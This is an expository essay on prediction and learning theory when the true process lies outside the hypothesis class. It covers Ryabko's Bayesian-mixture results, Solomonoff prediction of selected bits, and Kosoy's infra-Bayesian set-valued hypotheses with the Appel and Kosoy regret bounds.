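Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on learning theory, doubts that complex hypotheses are what prevents learning. In a comment on the post, he imagines an unknown function that assigns a number to every network of points and lines. There are two hypotheses: the number is the size of either the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the largest group in which no two points are joined. Both are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner can't simulate either hypothesis. But if the learner may choose a network and ask for its number, it can tell the hypotheses apart by picking 100 points that are all joined to each other, because the number is 100 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

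Pathak suspects that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class of hypotheses, not on how complex each one is. Pseudorandom generators support this view, because each seed gives a hypothesis that is fast to compute, but no fast learner can find the right seed.

His example is about identifying a hypothesis, but a learner also has to predict with it. When the next network arrives, the learner knows which number to compute but may not be able to compute it in time. A reference predictor that knows the function and has unlimited time incurs no loss, so the learner's epistemic regret can keep growing. A world too complex to simulate therefore limits what a learner can predict, but the learner may still discover rules that cover part of that world.

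### When a mixture is enough

Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, studied how well Bayesian mixtures can do for completely arbitrary classes of processes, including classes too large to list. If the true process is in the class, some mixture is always nearly as good as any other method. For any predictor ρ, there are countably many hypotheses in the class, with suitable weights, whose mixture satisfies

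expected regret of the mixture ≤ expected regret of ρ + 8 log n + smaller terms

after n steps, whichever member of the class is true. Over a million steps, 8 log n is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per step.

The proof considers the strings of length n to which some hypothesis gives about 2ʳ times the probability that ρ does. Ryabko picks hypotheses one at a time, each time choosing the one whose strings add the most ρ-probability to those already covered. Since ρ's probabilities add up to 1, about n·2ʳ picks are enough to cover nearly all the strings that matter. A hypothesis that far down the list has a weight of roughly 1/(n·2ʳ), so the mixture's loss is up to r + log n bits higher than the hypothesis's. But the hypothesis's loss is r bits lower than ρ's, so the mixture's loss exceeds ρ's by only the logarithmic term.

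The regret may still be large. Suppose the class contains every fixed sequence in which a third of the bits are ones in the long run. Someone who knew the sequence would lose nothing, but no predictor can guarantee an average loss below 0.918 bits per step across the class. Assigning probability 1/3 to a one at every step achieves that figure. By Ryabko's theorem, a mixture of countably many of the fixed sequences also achieves it, even though each of them alone is useless for predicting most of the others.

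### A class on which every mixture fails

The result changes if the data can come from any source and the class is only a set of forecasters to compare against. Ryabko constructs a class for which every Bayesian mixture has linear regret against the best forecaster in the class, although another method has sublinear regret.

The data use the symbols 0, 1 and 2. The class has one forecaster for every sequence of zeros and ones in which about a third are ones. As long as the data match its sequence, this forecaster assigns probability 1/3 to 1 and 2/3 to 0. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 forever. The table shows the approximate losses when the data follow one of these sequences for 1,000 steps.

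| Predictor | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| The forecaster for the actual sequence | 918 |
| A biased coin that never switches to 2 | 918 |
| Even guessing among the three symbols | 1,585 |
| Any mixture of the forecasters, averaged over sequences | At least 1,837 |

The mixture's loss has two parts. Even the best forecaster loses 918 bits, because it predicts its own sequence no better than a biased coin would. The mixture loses another 918 bits on average because it has to divide its weight among about 2⁹¹⁸ typical beginnings, and only forecasters that match the data so far contribute to its prediction. The biased coin avoids this second loss, but it isn't in the class, and no weighting of the forecasters reproduces it. Ryabko argues that other standard ways of combining forecasters also fail here, because any penalty for choosing among so many of them is too large.

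This failure requires an uncountable class, because a prior can give positive weight to every hypothesis in a countable one, and dominance then limits the regret against each of them. Programs are countable, so Ryabko's negative theorem does not apply to the Solomonoff prior or its time-bounded versions. For those priors, the danger is that every hypothesis in the class may predict badly, as the fixed coins did.

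### Enlarging the class

Ryabko advises making the class large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if no predictor can then bring the average loss to zero. The class can allow any unknown part of the process to be an arbitrary sequence.

For example, suppose each even-numbered bit repeats the odd-numbered bit before it, but the odd bits are arbitrary. The enlarged class contains every sequence that obeys this rule. One distribution treats each odd bit as a fair coin flip and predicts that the next bit will repeat it. It loses one bit on every odd position and nothing on the even ones, or 500,000 bits over a million steps, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss on every sequence in the class. If the learner has 1,024 equally likely candidate rules for the even bits, it can mix 1,024 such distributions, one for each rule, and lose at most ten bits more.

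The advice to use a larger class is sound as far as data is concerned, but incomplete for a learner with limited computing time. The larger class takes little computation in this example because someone knew which bits to leave open. Ryabko proves that a good prior exists but calls finding it a separate problem. The prior in his proof can need exponentially many hypotheses for each length of string, which no fast learner could handle. A larger class also doesn't help with pseudorandom generators, since the true generator and seed may already be in the class.

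Solomonoff's mixture can learn, without help, some rules that predict only some of a sequence's bits. The regret bound doesn't prove this, because it limits only the total loss. A learner that does well on the odd bits could lose more on the even ones and still satisfy the bound. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved it for deterministic rules in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. If a computable rule predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and never makes a mistake, the normalised mixture's probability for those bits converges to 1, however irregular the other bits are.

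The proof cuts off each rule-breaking program at its first violation. Because the violation marks where the output ends, the total weight of programs that print a string x and then break the rule is at most a constant multiple of 2^(−K(x)). The weight of programs that continue correctly exceeds this by a factor that grows without limit.

Normalisation matters here, unlike in most results about Solomonoff's method. The original mixture assigns some probability to the sequence stopping. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that obeys the copying rule but on which this probability does not converge to 0, so the probability of the correct even bit fails to converge to 1. Their positive theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how much experience the learner needs. It also does not cover rules that hold only with some probability.

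### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy's answer to the failure of realizability is infra-Bayesianism, which she described in AXRP episode 14 (2022) as a theory for analysing reinforcement learning when one can't assume that the environment is in the hypothesis class. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution under which the even bits repeat the odd ones, however the odd bits are distributed. The hypothesis is true if the actual process follows one of the distributions in the set.

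For log loss, treating the unknown bits as fair coin flips works just as well, but the difference matters for decisions. Suppose each round produces a pair of bits that follows the copying rule, and the agent first chooses one of two bets.

| Bet | Payment if it wins | Expected reward if the first bit is a fair coin | Guaranteed expected reward if the first bit is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two bits match | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
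| The first bit is 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that assumes a fair coin takes the second bet. If the first bit is always 1, this agent earns nothing in 1,000 rounds, while an agent that maximises the guaranteed reward earns 400. But if the coin is fair, the agent that maximises the guaranteed reward earns about 100 less than the other.

Regret against a set-valued hypothesis M compares the agent with this guarantee:

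regret against M = T × (best guaranteed reward per round under M) − expected total reward

T is the number of rounds, and the regret is the largest value of this difference over all environments consistent with M. This is minimax reasoning within each hypothesis, but the agent still has to learn which hypotheses are true, and several can be true at once. If the class also contains "the bits match and the first is a fair coin", and the coin is fair, an agent with low regret must earn close to 500. A cautious agent therefore loses little reward in the long run if a more informative hypothesis is available and true.

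Pathak had expected sets of distributions to be used differently. He suggested taking a set of priors and measuring the largest Bayesian regret under any of them. This is ordinary Bayesian regret if the set contains one prior, and worst-case regret if it contains all possible priors. Kosoy's definition also changes the reference agent, which knows only the true hypothesis's guarantee and not the exact environment.

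A weaker reference agent is easier to match, as with Kosoy's grouping of hypotheses by their structure. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but its guarantee in the betting game is zero, so achieving zero regret against it is trivial. A good regret bound is useful only if the hypothesis class contains true hypotheses with valuable guarantees.

### A market of hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for agents of this kind. In each round, the agent picks an action, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis assigns to every action a convex set of distributions over observations, which means the set contains every weighted average of its members. The environment can use any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for the chosen action, and its choice can depend on the whole history. A round may also be an episode of many steps, with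 the agent's policy for that episode as the action. Because the same sets apply in every round, no action can permanently reduce the reward the agent can guarantee itself, so no trap outlasts a round.

The agent needs a way to estimate what each action will produce. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market, with one imaginary bettor for each hypothesis. The bettors' wealth plays the role of Bayesian weights. Each bettor bets against odds that are inconsistent with its hypothesis, and the estimator sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

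Suppose the market gives the two bits an even chance of matching, while one hypothesis puts the chance at 90 per cent or more. The bettor uses the distribution in its set closest to the market's, which puts the chance at 90 per cent. By the paper's formula, its wealth is multiplied by 1.45 if the bits match and by 0.55 if they don't. These factors average 1 at the market's odds, so the bet is fair. If the hypothesis is true, however, the expected factor is at least 1.36. If the odds stayed wrong, a bettor with a true hypothesis would soon own more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible. The odds must therefore move close to the set or into it.

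The market's prediction can lie in the set allowed by a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees an action a reward of at least 0.7, the action earns 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. To correct this, Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. They also add a bettor with a uniform forecast, but only to prevent division by zero.

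### How tight the bounds are

Once it has an estimate, the agent balances earning reward against gathering information. Appel and Kosoy measure how hard this is by extending the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. For each hypothesis, a good mix of actions should either earn close to the guaranteed reward or be likely to reveal that the hypothesis and the estimate differ. Roughly, dec(ε) is the reward the agent may still lose per round against hypotheses that its actions can't distinguish from the estimate by more than a distance ε. The bound is

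regret ≤ 2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the estimator's total squared distance from the true hypothesis, and α limits its total overestimate of rewards. Each limit fails with probability at most δ. For a finite class of N hypotheses, β is ln(2N/δ), which is close to the value for Bayesian updating. For the same class, α grows like √T.

With 1,024 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5 and α about 5,400. If dec(ε) equals ε, the regret is at most about 15,000, or 1.5 per cent of the maximum reward.

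The coefficient can be much larger. With a silent prompt and a 20-bit password, most guesses earn nothing and reveal almost nothing, so dec(ε) stays at 1 until ε² falls below one in a million. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for roughly the first 20 million rounds, although trying every password takes only about one million rounds.

Appel and Kosoy also prove lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat, but these don't match the upper bounds. The next table gives the resulting orders of magnitude for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the regret due to estimation.

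| dec(ε) shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1,000 | None from this theorem |
| The square root of ε | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| The cube root of ε | 100,000 | 32,000 |

The bounds are tight enough to show which classes are learnable, in the broad sense that some algorithm keeps regret below T^c for some c < 1. If estimation error grows sublinearly, a class is learnable in this sense when dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε. No algorithm can achieve such regret when dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

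For infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many representative hypotheses and widen each one's set to include all nearby distributions. If any hypothesis in the class is true, its representative is then true too. An ordinary Bayesian approximation can't do this, because a single distribution close to the truth is still false.

They use a similar replacement for robust Markov decision processes, in which the environment picks each next state from a set of distributions. This class has infinitely many dimensions. For each state and time step, the replacement keeps one recommended action and one inequality about its results, and leaves everything else open. The replacement is true whenever the original hypothesis is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original.

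With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is at most of order H·√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew like T^(2/3) instead of √T. If we adjust for the two papers' different reward scales and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes smaller only after about S⁷A episodes. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes, which may be more than a learner would realistically get.

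### Running time and universal classes

Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency. Their general estimator keeps a bettor for every hypothesis and solves an optimisation problem to set the odds, so for large hypothesis classes it is as impractical as running every program. For robust Markov decision processes, they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T that depends only polynomially on the numbers of states, actions and steps.

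Set-valued hypotheses could still reduce the computation that a frugal universal prior requires. If the odd bits come from a pseudorandom generator, a fast learner can treat them as arbitrary and predict only the even bits. The reference agent then doesn't know the seed either. But someone still has to choose a language in which useful partial rules are short and easy to find. The original problem would also return if the even bits came from a second generator with a hidden seed.

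The theorems do not cover universal classes either. Silent password prompts of every length already ruled out a single learning rate for all recoverable environments, and for the same reason dec(ε) never shrinks for a class that contains them. Giving the bettors unequal starting wealth, such as 2^(−K), would let the estimation error vary with the hypothesis, much as log(1/w) does for a Bayesian learner. But Appel and Kosoy's coefficient is a single number for the whole class, and it would also have to vary with the hypothesis so that a long password weakened the bound only for its own hypothesis.
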